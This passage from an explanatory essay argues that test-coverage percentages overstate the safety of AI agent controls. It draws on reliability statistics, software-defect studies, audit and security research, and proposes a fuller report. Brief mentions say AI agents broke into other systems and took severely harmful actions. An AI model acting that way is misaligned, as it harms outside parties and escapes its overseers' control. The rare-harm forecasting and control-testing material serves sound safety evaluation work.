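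A developer's good record gives only limited confidence that its next product will be safe. If someone starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed *n* times out of *n*, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten safe products in a row. They find that combining a good record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

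Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure, and running 10,000 copies at once would still leave an average wait of 114 years.

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) applies this kind of reasoning to AI under IEC 61508. It cites a requirement of 3 million failure-free hours for the lowest of the standard's four safety levels and 300 million for the highest. Testing a thousand copies at once would take about four months for the lowest level and 34 years for the highest. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at the highest level, although another part of the standard recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate very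 high reliability.

However, these testing times apply to systems that work continuously, such as flight controls. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day, and testers can try an input every tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years fall to 1.3 years. Many AI controls are more like this. At ten attempts a second, a company could make 30 million attempts on the software part of its approval rule in about five weeks.

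The test would also need an automated way to judge whether 30 million results are correct, and enough realistic inputs to make the attempts worthwhile. Butler and Finelli warn that checking the answers can take longer than running the program. The employee who approves payments could not make 30 million decisions for the test.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Researchers can also study rare failures in a language model by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer, even if the model never gives that answer during the test. They can do this because the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text.

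Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such probabilities to predict what would happen with many more questions. They measured the probability of a harmful answer for each question in a small test set, took the ten questions with the highest probabilities and extended the trend. In the pattern they found, each tenfold increase in the number of questions divides the logarithm of the highest probability by roughly the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two:

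| Number of questions | Highest probability of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no harmful answer and record a pass. The 3/n bound would then put the failure rate at no more than 0.3%, which allows up to 300 harmful answers in 100,000 questions but doesn't show whether to expect any. The forecast is that at least one of those 100,000 questions will probably be dangerous.

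Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

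The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. This matters because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 answers to each request and checking them for a key ingredient. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time. This version is closer to what a company would want to know, but it requires many more answers from the model.

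The total risk can be high even if no single question is very dangerous. If each of a million questions has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. A company that removed only the worst questions from its tests would miss this risk.

The method has not been checked at the scale of a large AI service. The largest forecast covered about 1,000 times as many questions as the test, while popular models answer billions. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but they couldn't generate enough questions to check. They also drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when a question fails. To reduce this problem, they suggest repeating the forecast after release with questions from real users.

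## Whether higher coverage has gone with fewer failures in practice

If testing more of a system makes it safer, well-tested code should have fewer bugs after release, and companies that test their controls thoroughly should have fewer accounting errors and security breaches. Researchers have looked for these patterns in real failures, which is an advantage over laboratory experiments with mutants and random test suites. However, the tests were not assigned at random, because developers and managers chose what to test, often where they expected trouble.

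### Bugs in 100 open-source projects

Kochhar, Lo and colleagues (2017), in *Code coverage and postrelease defects*, studied 100 open-source Java projects with at least 5,000 lines of code each. For each project, they took a release at least six months old, ran the developers' own tests on it, and counted the bugs reported in that version. Coverage ranged from 0.1% to 93% and averaged 38%.

Kochhar and colleagues found that projects with higher coverage did not have significantly fewer bugs. The correlation was −0.06 for the number of bugs and +0.16 for bugs per line of code, and both could easily be due to chance. They did not adjust for the number of users. Projects with many users probably receive more bug reports, so a popular, well-tested project could look worse than an obscure, barely tested one.

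They also compared 33,798 individual source files, and found a correlation of only −0.02 between coverage and bugs per line. They concluded that there was no correlation at this level, but their totals for files with different coverage look more favourable (the last column follows from their counts of bugs and lines):

| Coverage of the file | Files | Bugs | Bugs per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
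| Below 30% | 20,212 | 588 | 0.27 |
| 30% to 60% | 2,734 | 84 | 0.22 |
| 60% to 80% | 3,644 | 78 | 0.16 |
| 80% or more | 7,208 | 91 | 0.14 |

The best-covered files had about half as many bugs per line as the worst-covered ones. The correlation can still be tiny because at least 97% of files had no recorded bug at every level of coverage. The lowest-coverage group had 2.9 bugs per 100 files and the highest had 1.3. If each bug was in a different file, this difference would produce a correlation between coverage and bugs of only about −0.05 across the two groups. Chen and colleagues described a similar limit for faults that very few test suites detect.

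The table doesn't adjust for other differences between files, so Kochhar and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounted for each file's complexity, how often developers changed it and how many other classes it used. Each additional percentage point of branch coverage went with 0.3% fewer bugs. They call the effect very small, but going from 0% to 100% coverage would correspond to about 26% fewer bugs, with a margin of error from roughly 10% to 40%. Changes to the code had a stronger association with bugs. One extra change per month went with about 7% more bugs, so about four extra changes a month would offset the whole difference between no coverage and full coverage.

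These estimates rest on incomplete records. The 100 projects had about 2,270 reported bugs, but the counts for individual files add up to only 841, partly because developers did not always mention the bug report when they recorded a repair. Kochhar and colleagues could not trace those bugs to a file. If developers of well-tested code kept better records, its files would appear to have more bugs, relative to other files, than they really did.

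### Code that is riskier or used more often

Mockus, Nagappan and Dinh-Trong studied two commercial products in 2009, Windows Vista and an Avaya system that produces reports for call centres. As Kochhar and colleagues describe the results, the simple correlation between coverage and failures was slightly negative for Avaya but positive for Microsoft, meaning that the parts of Windows with higher coverage tended to have more failures. Failures were also strongly correlated with the size and complexity of the code and with how often developers changed it. After adjusting for such factors, Mockus and his colleagues found that higher coverage went with slightly fewer failures.

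The likely explanation is that developers write more tests for complicated code that changes often, and this code fails more often anyway. An analysis that doesn't adjust for how difficult the code is will wrongly attribute the code's failures to the tests. *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality* (Gren and Antinyan, 2019) reports that, in the same study, effort rose exponentially as coverage increased steadily. The last few percentage points therefore take the most effort, and a team might prevent more failures by spending that effort elsewhere.

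Researchers can adjust only for what they have measured, and they often lack data on how much people use each part of a program. Data on Eclipse, a program for writing software, show the effect of this. *Does Unit-Tested Code Crash?* (Chioteli, Batas and Spinellis, 2019) analysed 126,026 error reports that one release of Eclipse generated automatically. Each report lists the methods that were running when the error occurred, and the study looked at the ten most recent. Eclipse's tests ran 33% of its methods. Of these, 8.5% appeared in an error report, compared with 2.4% of the methods that no test ran.

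Tests and users both tend to run the most central parts of a program, so those parts are more likely to be running when something goes wrong. Testing a method almost certainly doesn't itself make the method three and a half times as likely to crash. The approval rule for payments by the company's AI agent may well have both the most tests and the most failures because the agent makes payments all day.

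Chioteli and colleagues made a stricter comparison among the 9,523 methods in the error reports. They counted a method as tested only if its class had its own tests and those tests ran nearly all of its lines. They counted a method as crashed only if it was the last one running when the error occurred. Of the 589 tested methods, 67 crashed (11.4%), compared with 1,099 of the other 8,934 (12.3%). The difference was well within what chance could produce.

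This result is weak evidence against testing, because every method in the comparison had already appeared in an error report. The comparison would have left out any method that tests had made reliable enough never to appear in one. Some of the "crashed" methods were working correctly and only reported a fault elsewhere. Chioteli and colleagues say they have not shown that tests fail to reduce crashes, and suggest that the tests may have removed many faults before the release.

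Code covered by tests can also have proportionally fewer bug fixes than other code. Bach, Andrzejak and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Coverage on Bug Density*, followed SAP HANA, a commercial database system with several million lines of code, for about a year. They recorded which lines the tests ran about twice a week, then checked where engineers fixed 16,215 bugs. If coverage made no difference and tests ran, say, 70% of the code, about 70% of the fixes should have been in that code. In 70 of the 72 periods, the covered code had fewer fixes than that, even though the researchers counted every unclear case as covered, which made coverage look less useful.

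SAP keeps its coverage figures confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much lower the bug rate was, though Bach and colleagues say the reduction was not large. They also point out that untested code may be the hardest to test, such as the parts that handle rare errors or depend on many other components. Programmers might make more mistakes there even if they tested it. The study also counted bugs that SAP found in its own later testing, not just failures that customers experienced.

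To simplify the comparison, Gren and Antinyan selected 680 files from a large telecommunications company. Throughout a year of development, tests had run either all of the code in each file or none of it. The correlation with later defects was −0.17 for statement coverage and −0.19 for branch coverage. By the usual definition of the correlation they used, if you pick one fully covered file and one uncovered file at random, the chance that the covered file has fewer defects is 17 to 19 percentage points higher than the chance that it has more. The difference is real but modest, and several fully covered files still had multiple defects.

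The researchers did not adjust for size, complexity or changes. They assumed these were similar in the two groups because the company's software designers showed no sign of choosing what to test on that basis. This is a weak reason not to adjust, since people may not notice their own habits and a short file is easier to cover completely than a long one. As in the SAP study, the defects included those found in later rounds of testing before release.

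Tauriainen (2023), in *Correlation of Unit Test Code Coverage with Software Quality*, reviewed 22 studies and counted 15 that found at least a slight correlation and seven that found none. This count does not settle the question. The seven include Gren and Antinyan's study, which found a weak, statistically significant correlation, and the 15 include one by Kochhar and colleagues, whose summary reports no correlation across files. Some of the 22 studies surveyed developers' opinions instead of counting bugs.

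The two studies that adjusted for complexity and change (Mockus et al. and Kochhar et al.) both found slightly fewer failures in code with higher coverage. This is probably the best available estimate, although neither study can show that the tests caused the difference. The estimate is also an average over files, so it gives little assurance about any particular program with 95% coverage. Untested code is still a sensible place to look for defects. In seven open-source systems, Petrić et al. (2018) found large numbers of them in code that no unit test had covered.

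### Clean reports before a correction

Financial reporting offers evidence on whether tests of controls give warning of a failure. Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX) requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting and state whether those controls are effective. Many also need an auditor's opinion on the controls. Companies must disclose any *material weakness*, the most serious category of control problem.

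Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had to correct their published accounts and whose errors they could link to weak controls. Only 32.4% of these companies had disclosed a material weakness in the control reports published with the original, incorrect accounts. The rest had declared their controls effective, and their auditors had not reported a weakness either. The share that disclosed a weakness declined over time.

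In effect, 32.4% is a catch rate for real flaws instead of planted ones, but it counts only weaknesses that led to an error somebody later found and corrected, so it leaves out companies whose accounts are still wrong without anyone having noticed. Rice and Weber acknowledge that the result may not apply to weaknesses that never led to a correction.

The catch rate also depends on which failures are counted. The American Accounting Association describes a follow-up study of 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Before the correction, 134 had reported material weaknesses. Of the other 525, 314 acknowledged weaknesses afterwards. The companies that gave a warning were therefore 20% of all 659, or 30% of the 448 that reported weaknesses before or after the correction. The second figure is closer to what Rice and Weber measured, but it may include some weaknesses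 that were obvious only in hindsight, since a company that has just corrected its accounts has a strong reason to conclude that its controls were weak.

A report that misses most failures can still be informative. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 companies will have to correct their accounts because of weak controls, and 16 of them report a weakness beforehand. Another 100 companies report a weakness but never need to correct anything:

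| Control report | Companies | Later correct their accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a weakness | 116 | 16 | 14% |
| Reports effective controls | 884 | 34 | 4% |

An investor would be right to worry more about companies that report a weakness, but two-thirds of the failures would still come from companies with clean reports, because there are so many more of them. Rice and Weber's study can't show how much lower the risk is for companies with clean reports, because it includes only companies whose accounts were wrong.

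Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to disclose an existing weakness if they needed outside capital, were larger or paid their auditor more for services other than the audit. Companies were more likely to disclose one if the auditor had put in more effort, or if they had recently changed their auditor or management. Clients of the largest audit firms disclosed fewer of their weaknesses, though Rice and Weber are less sure that this result would hold beyond the companies they studied, because auditors also influence whether a company corrects its accounts. Like a company that needs outside capital, a company trying to sell an AI agent has an incentive to report that its controls work.

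The number of reported weaknesses can also rise because people look harder. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* reports that the share of finance industry companies reporting ineffective controls rose from 9.5% in 2020 to 18.8% in 2021. Audit Analytics, which sells such data, attributes the increase to new regulatory guidance for shell companies that raise money to buy other businesses. The guidance led many of these companies to correct their accounts. Their controls had not necessarily become worse.

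### Security controls and breaches

The closest comparison for an AI company is probably cybersecurity, where an attacker chooses the target and a breach can stay hidden. In *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, Woods and Böhme propose a model for inferring underlying factors, such as how secure a company is, from several imperfect indicators. They show how simple statistical relationships can lead to spurious conclusions about security.

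Suppose thorough testing of controls really does halve a company's chance of a breach. Half of 10,000 companies are attractive targets, such as banks, and most of these test their controls thoroughly. The other half attract fewer attackers, and most of them do little testing. Companies that test thoroughly also have better monitoring, so they discover 90% of their breaches, while the others discover only 50%:

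| Type of company | Companies | Breached in a year | Breaches discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive target, thorough testing | 4,000 | 400 (10%) | 360 (9%) |
| Attractive target, little testing | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| Other company, thorough testing | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 18 (1.8%) |
| Other company, little testing | 4,000 | 160 (4%) | 80 (2%) |

A researcher who ignored the type of company would find known breaches at 7.6% of the companies with thorough testing (378 of 5,000) and 3.6% of the others (180 of 5,000), so testing would seem to double the risk. If the researcher compared only attractive targets, the rates would be 9% with thorough testing and 10% without it, and testing would seem to reduce the risk by a tenth. To find that testing halves the risk, the researcher would also need to know how many breaches each group had missed.

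The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) explains why data on harm is hard to get. Some failures go undetected, organisations underreport the incidents they know about, and indirect costs are difficult to add up. The Atlantic Council still wants policymakers to treat harm as the main outcome, instead of internal measures such as the number of vulnerabilities discovered, and argues that they should not wait for perfect data. Woods and Böhme warn that looking only at harm "breeds fatalism", and find their model most useful for evaluating security measures. These positions are compatible, because testing whether a control works requires measuring both the control and the harm at the same companies.

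Insurers are well placed to study this because they can compare the controls customers describe in their applications with the claims those customers later make. But they have no claims from the companies they refused to insure, and some losses are too small to claim for. An insurer may also sell security services or recommend a partner's products, and so benefit from a finding that these prevent losses. Readers should check for this interest before relying on an insurer's figures.

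Another approach is to compare the same company before and after it starts testing its controls. This removes the effect of any constant difference between companies, such as working in an industry that attracts attackers. But companies often start testing because they have just had a year with many failures. If that was partly bad luck, the next year will probably have fewer failures even if the tests have no effect.

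### Certificates that companies choose to seek

Certificates add another difficulty because companies decide whether to apply. A company with good controls may apply because it expects to pass easily. Its low incident rate would then be evidence that careful companies get certificates, but it wouldn't show that the certificate made anyone more careful. A certificate that reliably identifies careful companies is still useful to buyers. But if a regulator made it compulsory because of those figures, incidents might not fall.

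The selection can also go the other way, as with the trust seals that some websites display to reassure customers. A famous shop has little need of a seal, while a dishonest website has a lot to gain from one. Suppose there are 900 honest websites and 100 dishonest ones, and that 10% of the honest ones apply for a seal, compared with 30% of the dishonest ones. The certifier receives 90 honest applications and 30 dishonest ones. What the seal is worth depends on how many of the dishonest applicants it rejects:

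| Dishonest applicants rejected | Sites with a seal | Dishonest sites with a seal | Dishonest sites without a seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 30 (25%) | 70 (8%) |
| 90% | 93 | 3 (3%) | 97 (11%) |

If the certifier accepts everyone, a customer is safer on a website without a seal. If the certifier checks strictly, the seal is good evidence of honesty, even though dishonest websites are just as keen to apply. The certifier earns fees from the websites it accepts, so it has a financial reason to be lenient and to publish whatever figures make those websites look safe. The accusations of copied SOC 2 reports concern the same weakness.

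Nobody can fill in this table for AI certificates without knowing how many unsafe applicants the certifiers reject. Some of the certificates are only about a year old, so their holders have had little time to build up a record of incidents. Anthropic learned of its models' break-ins by searching its old transcripts, so a company that never searched its own could report no incidents and appear safer. None of the studies of software, accounts and security described here measured AI controls, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether testing those controls prevents harm.

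An AI company that runs many similar agents could get more direct evidence from an experiment. It could choose half of the agents at random, test and repair their controls first, and test the remaining agents a few months later, while monitoring all of them in the same way. Random choice would prevent the riskiest agents from getting most of the early tests, and equal monitoring would give each group's incidents the same chance of discovery.

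The main obstacle is that such an experiment needs many incidents. If testing halves the rate, and the two groups do the same amount of work, the company would need about 49 incidents among the untested agents and 24 among the tested ones to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Few companies would have that many serious incidents, or be willing to wait for them. Several companies could pool their results, or one company could count minor incidents, such as an unapproved payment that an employee noticed and reversed. But fewer minor incidents would not necessarily mean fewer serious ones, since a control that stops mistaken payments may do nothing to stop an agent from breaking into another company's computers.

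## How to report coverage so that it is not read as low risk

A company can change how it reports its tests without waiting for an experiment like that. "95% of controls tested" is misleading largely because it merges several counts into one figure. If the company publishes the counts separately, readers can see where the evidence is strong or weak.

### Seven fields and the mistakes they prevent

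A fuller report would have seven fields, each of which guards against a particular misreading:

| Field | Misreading it prevents | Evidence that the problem is real |
|---|---|---|
| Risks identified, and how many have a control | A full list of controls covers every danger | None of five major frameworks addressed employees' use of unapproved AI tools |
| Controls listed and excluded, with reasons | A higher percentage means more testing | Arithmetic: the same tests can give 71% or 98% |
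| How the company tested each control | Reading a policy is as good as attacking the control | Anthropic's prompts stated that agents had no internet access when they did |
| Catch rate on planted faults | A pass means that the control works | Three small test suites missed about half of the loosened permissions in AI agents |
| Date and system version | An old result applies to the current system | Rates of severely harmful actions ranged from 12% to 82% across eight Claude models |
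| Limits on failure rates for the controls that guard the largest losses | All controls matter equally, and one pass is enough | Arithmetic: 25 passes in a row can't rule out an 11% failure rate |
| What the company did not test, and why | Anything missing from the report is unimportant | Apple's "goto fail" fault left a line that no test could run |

The last column supports the claim that these problems exist or can distort the percentage. The claim that readers would make fewer mistakes with the longer report is an inference.

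Some fields need rules, or a company could fill them in to its own advantage. The company should list risks separately from controls, drawing for example on past incidents and outsiders' attempts to cause harm. Otherwise it will tend to list the risks it already controls. It should count each control once, under the most demanding test it has passed. It should also describe the adversary, since two employees working for an afternoon are a much weaker test than a specialist team working for two weeks. The version should include the model and the prompt. The last field follows NIST's advice to document the risks that an organisation will not or cannot measure.

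### The company's 95%, rewritten

Here is how the invented company could report its tests. All 95 tested controls passed, as before.

| Field | Result |
|---|---|
| Risks | 60 identified, 48 with at least one control. The 12 without a control include employees pasting customer data into their own chatbots. |
| Controls | 110 in the framework. The company excluded 10 because it doesn't train models, listed 100 and tested 95. |
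| Method | 40 by reading documents, 25 by operating the control in ordinary conditions, 30 by operating it against an adversary |
| Planted faults | Tests caught 15 of 20: all 10 switched-off controls and 5 of 10 loosened permissions. |
| Version | 70 controls tested on the current version, 25 on an earlier one |
| Largest losses | Emptied bank account: 300 attempts, all blocked (failure rate at most 1%, with 95% confidence). Leak of customers' bank details: 60 attempts, all blocked (at most 4.9%). |
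| Not tested | 3 controls that the model's developer doesn't let outsiders test, and 2 whose tests would interrupt live payments |

Coverage is still 95%, but the company has operated only 55 of its 100 controls, and an adversary has tried to get past only 30. The tests caught 75% of the planted faults, which is a rough figure because there were only 20, and it doesn't mean that a quarter of the controls are broken. The breakdown by fault type is more useful, because it shows that the tests often miss loosened permissions.

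Even these totals leave out something important. An adversary tested 30 controls, and 25 of the 95 tests are out of date, but the two counts might overlap. If all 25 outdated tests were adversarial, only five controls would have faced an adversary on the current version. If none were, all 30 would have. The company can settle this by reporting method and version together:

| Most demanding test | Current version | Earlier version | Total |
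|---|---|---|---|
| Documents read | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Operated in ordinary conditions | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Operated against an adversary | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| **Total** | **70** | **25** | **95** |

In this case, an adversary has tried to get past only 15 of the 100 controls in their current form. This pattern is plausible because adversarial tests cost the most and a company may be slow to repeat them.

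The longer report supports several decisions that the 95% figure does not. Suppose the board has to decide whether to let the agent make payments of any size. The longer report shows that the control on the bank account probably fails no more than 1% of the time, while the 95% figure doesn't show whether that control was tested. With one dangerous attempt a year and $50 million at stake, the expected loss is up to $500,000 a year, which the board can compare with the cost of asking the bank to limit transfers.

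A customer can decide whether to give the agent its bank details. If the filter has to stop 1,000 leaks a year, a failure rate of 4.9% would let 49 through. The true rate may be much lower, but the customer can reasonably ask for more attempts before sharing the data. The company's engineers can see that they should improve the tests for permissions and repeat the 15 outdated adversarial tests. Whoever sets the budget can see that 12 risks have no control, and that testing the last five controls would not change this.

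Neither report is enough to decide that the agent's total risk is acceptable. The longer one gives failure rates for only two hazards, and the list of 60 risks may be incomplete.

### What Google shows its developers

Google has measured what happens when developers see different kinds of information about their tests. Google engineer Ivanković (2014) described three views of code coverage. Some people want to enforce a minimum on all code, some use coverage only to find areas that need more tests, and some consider it harmful because it gives a false sense of security.

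In Google's guidance, Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020) call 60% code coverage "acceptable", 75% "commendable" and 90% "exemplary", but say that no single figure suits every product. The right level depends on how important the code is, how often it changes and how long people will use it. They would rather see a team go from 30% to 70% than from 90% to 95%. They also think discussing particular untested lines is more valuable than the percentage.

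At Google, another engineer reviews code before it goes into use, and the review tool colours each line to show whether tests ran it. *Productive Coverage* (Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which researchers hid this information in about 29,000 randomly chosen reviews over three months in 2019 and compared them with a similar number of ordinary reviews. Coverage did not rise significantly more when people could see it, but reviewers worked faster, with a median of 584 seconds of active reviewing instead of 658.

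Displaying coverage may still help improve tests, and the effect might be larger at a company that is just starting to measure it. Most of the changes in this study already had over 90% coverage when the review began. Google had also displayed coverage for years, so developers in both groups had probably learned to expect it.

The researchers then built a tool that comments on particular pieces of untested code if similar code elsewhere at Google is well tested or runs often. During the rollout, the tool also recorded comments on other changes without showing them to anyone. Coverage of the code in question improved during review for 8% of these hidden comments. It improved for 12% of the visible comments that received no feedback, which made up almost 90% of visible comments, and for more than half of those that received positive feedback. The last figure partly reflects which comments developers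 liked. Coverage of the whole change stayed exactly the same in 47% of changes with hidden comments and 41% of those with visible ones. Pointing out specific gaps therefore helped modestly.

Google does something similar with mutants. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) explain in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* that calculating a mutation score for all of Google's code would take too much computing, and that developers would find the score hard to act on. The review tool instead shows developers individual mutants that their tests failed to catch, each next to the line it changes. It creates at most one mutant per line, only in lines that tests already run, and shows at most seven per file. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask for a better test, and a developer can mark a mutant as "Not useful".

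Petrović and colleagues analysed almost 15 million mutants from six years of use. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more they changed its tests (a correlation of 0.9 between exposure and the average number of test changes). In projects that displayed only coverage, the correlation was −0.24. New mutants became less likely to survive in files where developers had already seen many (a correlation of −0.50), so developers were not just writing tests for the mutants they had been shown. The study was not fully randomised, and projects chose whether to use mutation testing, so some of the difference may be due to the teams that chose it.

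They also looked at 1,502 high-priority bugs recently fixed at Google. Existing tests had already run the code containing these bugs, so coverage would not have helped. For 1,043 of them, or 70%, at least one mutant survived the existing tests but was killed by the test added with the fix. A developer who had seen that mutant might have written the test earlier and found the bug. But the researchers generated every mutant their system could make for each line, whereas reviewers see at most one per line. This matters less because tests usually kill either all the mutants on a line or none of them, but the share of bugs that reviewers could have caught is probably somewhat below 70%.

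The researchers examined 50 of the remaining bugs by hand. For 23 of them, no obvious type of mutant would have helped, for example because the bug was a subtle change to a configuration. They say that mutants help check whether programmers implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the correct algorithm. Similarly, planted faults in the approval rule can't show whether 7 is the right threshold.

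The invented company should show the five loosened permissions that its tests missed to the people who can improve those tests. The evidence for this comes from programmers, so applying it to people who manage controls is an inference. But sharing the missed faults takes almost no extra work, because the company already knows which faults it planted.

### Counting the doubts that remain

Engineers who build aircraft, railways and nuclear plants often write an *assurance case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe or has some other important property. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) proposes a way to express how much confidence such an argument deserves. The writer of the assurance case lists reasons to doubt a claim, tries to eliminate each one, and reports the number eliminated out of the number identified.

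Their example is a program with four blocks of code, in which they look only for errors that make a block fail every time it runs. One successful test runs three of the blocks and eliminates three of the four doubts, so confidence is 3/4.

Goodenough and colleagues warn that 3/4 means only that one block has never run, not that the program has a 75% probability of being free of the errors tested for. For the same reason, nobody should simplify 2/4 to 1/2, because 2/4 leaves two doubts and 1/2 leaves only one. They also list doubts about the test itself: the oracle could be wrong, the results could come from another version of the system, or the record of which blocks ran could be mistaken. A company could ask the same questions about each of its 95 passes.

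In the NASA report *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, Graydon (2016) criticises the count for treating all doubts as equally important. Suppose an engineer has two doubts about a test report: the team may have tested the wrong version of the software, or a random memory error may have changed the report's text. Eliminating either doubt gives a score of 1/2, but the wrong version is a far more serious possibility. Two honest analysts can also score the same gap in testing as 1/2 or 3/4, depending on whether they count routes through a program or blocks of code.

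The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, whose work Goodenough and colleagues build on, put tests in a fixed order, with each test including all the earlier ones. A claim that passed four tests therefore always had more support than a similar claim that passed three in the same series, though nobody could say how much more. Without the fixed order, a claim that passes more tests can have weaker support. Graydon accepts that a simple count might still be useful, but in 2016 he knew of no study showing that its benefits outweigh the errors it could cause.

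Cohen also held that a claim rises in rank when it passes a test in a new kind of circumstance, but not when the same test is repeated. If the 300 attempts on the bank account were all small variations on one trick, they provide a lot of evidence about that trick but little about any other. The company should therefore report how many kinds of attack it tried as well as the number of attempts.

Goodenough and colleagues, in later work that Graydon quotes, advise people to focus on the doubts that remain instead of the fraction eliminated. The company can do this without calculating a score. Its remaining doubts include 12 risks without controls, five untested controls, 25 outdated tests and five planted faults that the tests missed. Adding these up would be a mistake, because one of the 12 risks could matter more than all 25 outdated tests.

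### How people read confidence figures

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. Thirteen had a negative opinion of methods that express confidence as a number, and only two had used one on a real system. Ten mentioned that the results are hard to interpret. For example, it may be unclear whether a result of 0.82 is enough to deploy the system, or whether 0.87 would be. Some worried that people who don't know the method would trust an unreliable number because numbers elsewhere in engineering usually deserve trust. Without a number, they said, these people would have to look at the evidence.

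This is close to the concern about "95% tested", but it is limited evidence about readers. The participants came from the researchers' professional networks, and they mostly described their own work and how they expected others to react. The study didn't test what board members or customers conclude from reading reports.

The interviews offer some support for listing doubts. Twelve participants had used the approach, and one said it had revealed about 25 problems that their organisation had missed in earlier safety cases. Participants also said that a writer can reword ordinary claims as doubts and then eliminate them, which makes the case look stronger. They thought readers who don't know the method may unfairly criticise a report for listing so many doubts, even resolved ones. A company that publishes its gaps could face the same unfair criticism when a competitor publishes only "95%".

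Figures are also easy to misread when a conclusion depends on several of them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small part of an argument that an AI model would not help people carry out cyberattacks. That part has seven components. If all seven must hold and they are independent, 95% confidence in each gives only about 70% confidence in the conclusion, though a reader could easily assume it was 95% too. Reaching 95% confidence in the conclusion would require about 99.3% confidence in each component.

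Barrett and colleagues recommend using pictures instead of text where possible for executives with little technical background. A chart of the 60 risks, with the 12 uncontrolled ones in red, would probably help. A single green light for the whole system would have the same fault as the single percentage.

*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes a framework that converts evidence from different tools into success or failure and combines the results into an overall status for a system or an organisation. Lupo, Vo and Locke argue that occasional audits can't keep up with AI agents that change quickly, and that companies should update the evidence continuously. This is a good reason to report the version and date of every test. But if passing a document review and resisting an attack both count as "success", the overall status hides a difference that matters to readers.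 A company that uses such a system should let them see the method behind each result.

Researchers could test the longer report on readers, which would cost far less than waiting for incidents. They could randomly give some readers "95% tested, all passed" and others the seven fields, then ask whether the agent could still cause a serious loss and whether anyone had tried to break the control on the bank account. If 60% of readers misunderstood the short version and 30% misunderstood the long one, about 42 readers in each group would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

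The longer report also fails if nobody reads it. According to deepdelver, some large customers ticked a box for a SOC 2 report without opening it. The company should therefore put the main limitations in the same sentence as the percentage, for example: "We tested 95 of our 100 controls, 15 of them against an adversary on the current version, and 12 of our 60 known risks have no control."

### Cost, attackers and comparisons

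Thirteen of the 19 practitioners in Diemert and colleagues' study named extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence. Much of the work for the seven fields is counting. A company that has tested 95 controls should already know how and when it tested them, and if it doesn't, discovering that is useful. Planting faults and making hundreds of attempts take more work, so the company can limit the attempts to the few controls that guard against the largest losses. Google keeps mutation testing practical by changing only code that is under review. At Meta, according to *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025), language models create the mutants and write tests to detect them. Automating the attempts doesn't help when the control is an employee who approves payments, because 300 fake invoices would take up too much of that person's time. The company could use 25 and report the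 wider range of possible failure rates.

The more serious risk is that a public list of untested controls shows attackers where to start. The company can publish the counts and give the names of the controls only to its board, its auditor, regulators and customers who agree to keep them confidential. The US Department of Homeland Security made a similar choice when it left the results of its airport tests out of the public summary. But a company might also withhold the names to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies. Someone independent should see the full report and confirm that the public counts match it.

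The existing percentages don't let a buyer compare vendors reliably, because each vendor chooses what to count. The seven fields don't produce a ranking either, and two vendors may define a risk or an adversary differently, so a buyer comparing ten vendors may still prefer one number. An independent tester could provide a better comparison by planting the same 20 faults in every vendor's system and publishing the percentage of each type that each vendor's tests caught. This would compare the vendors' tests but not their overall risk, because their agents and possible losses would still differ.

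Companies could also game the new fields by planting obvious faults, hiring a weak adversary or splitting easy risks into several. At Google, Petrović and colleagues found no sign that developers wrote minimal tests just to get rid of mutants, and developers and reviewers often rejected mutants that would have led to poor tests. However, Google didn't judge developers by a mutation score, so they had little reason to cheat. A company that ties bonuses or contracts to its catch rate should expect more gaming, and should have an outsider choose new faults for each round. This advice is an inference, but a test suite's catch rate on faults it has already been tested on can't show how well it would find others.

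### Minimum thresholds

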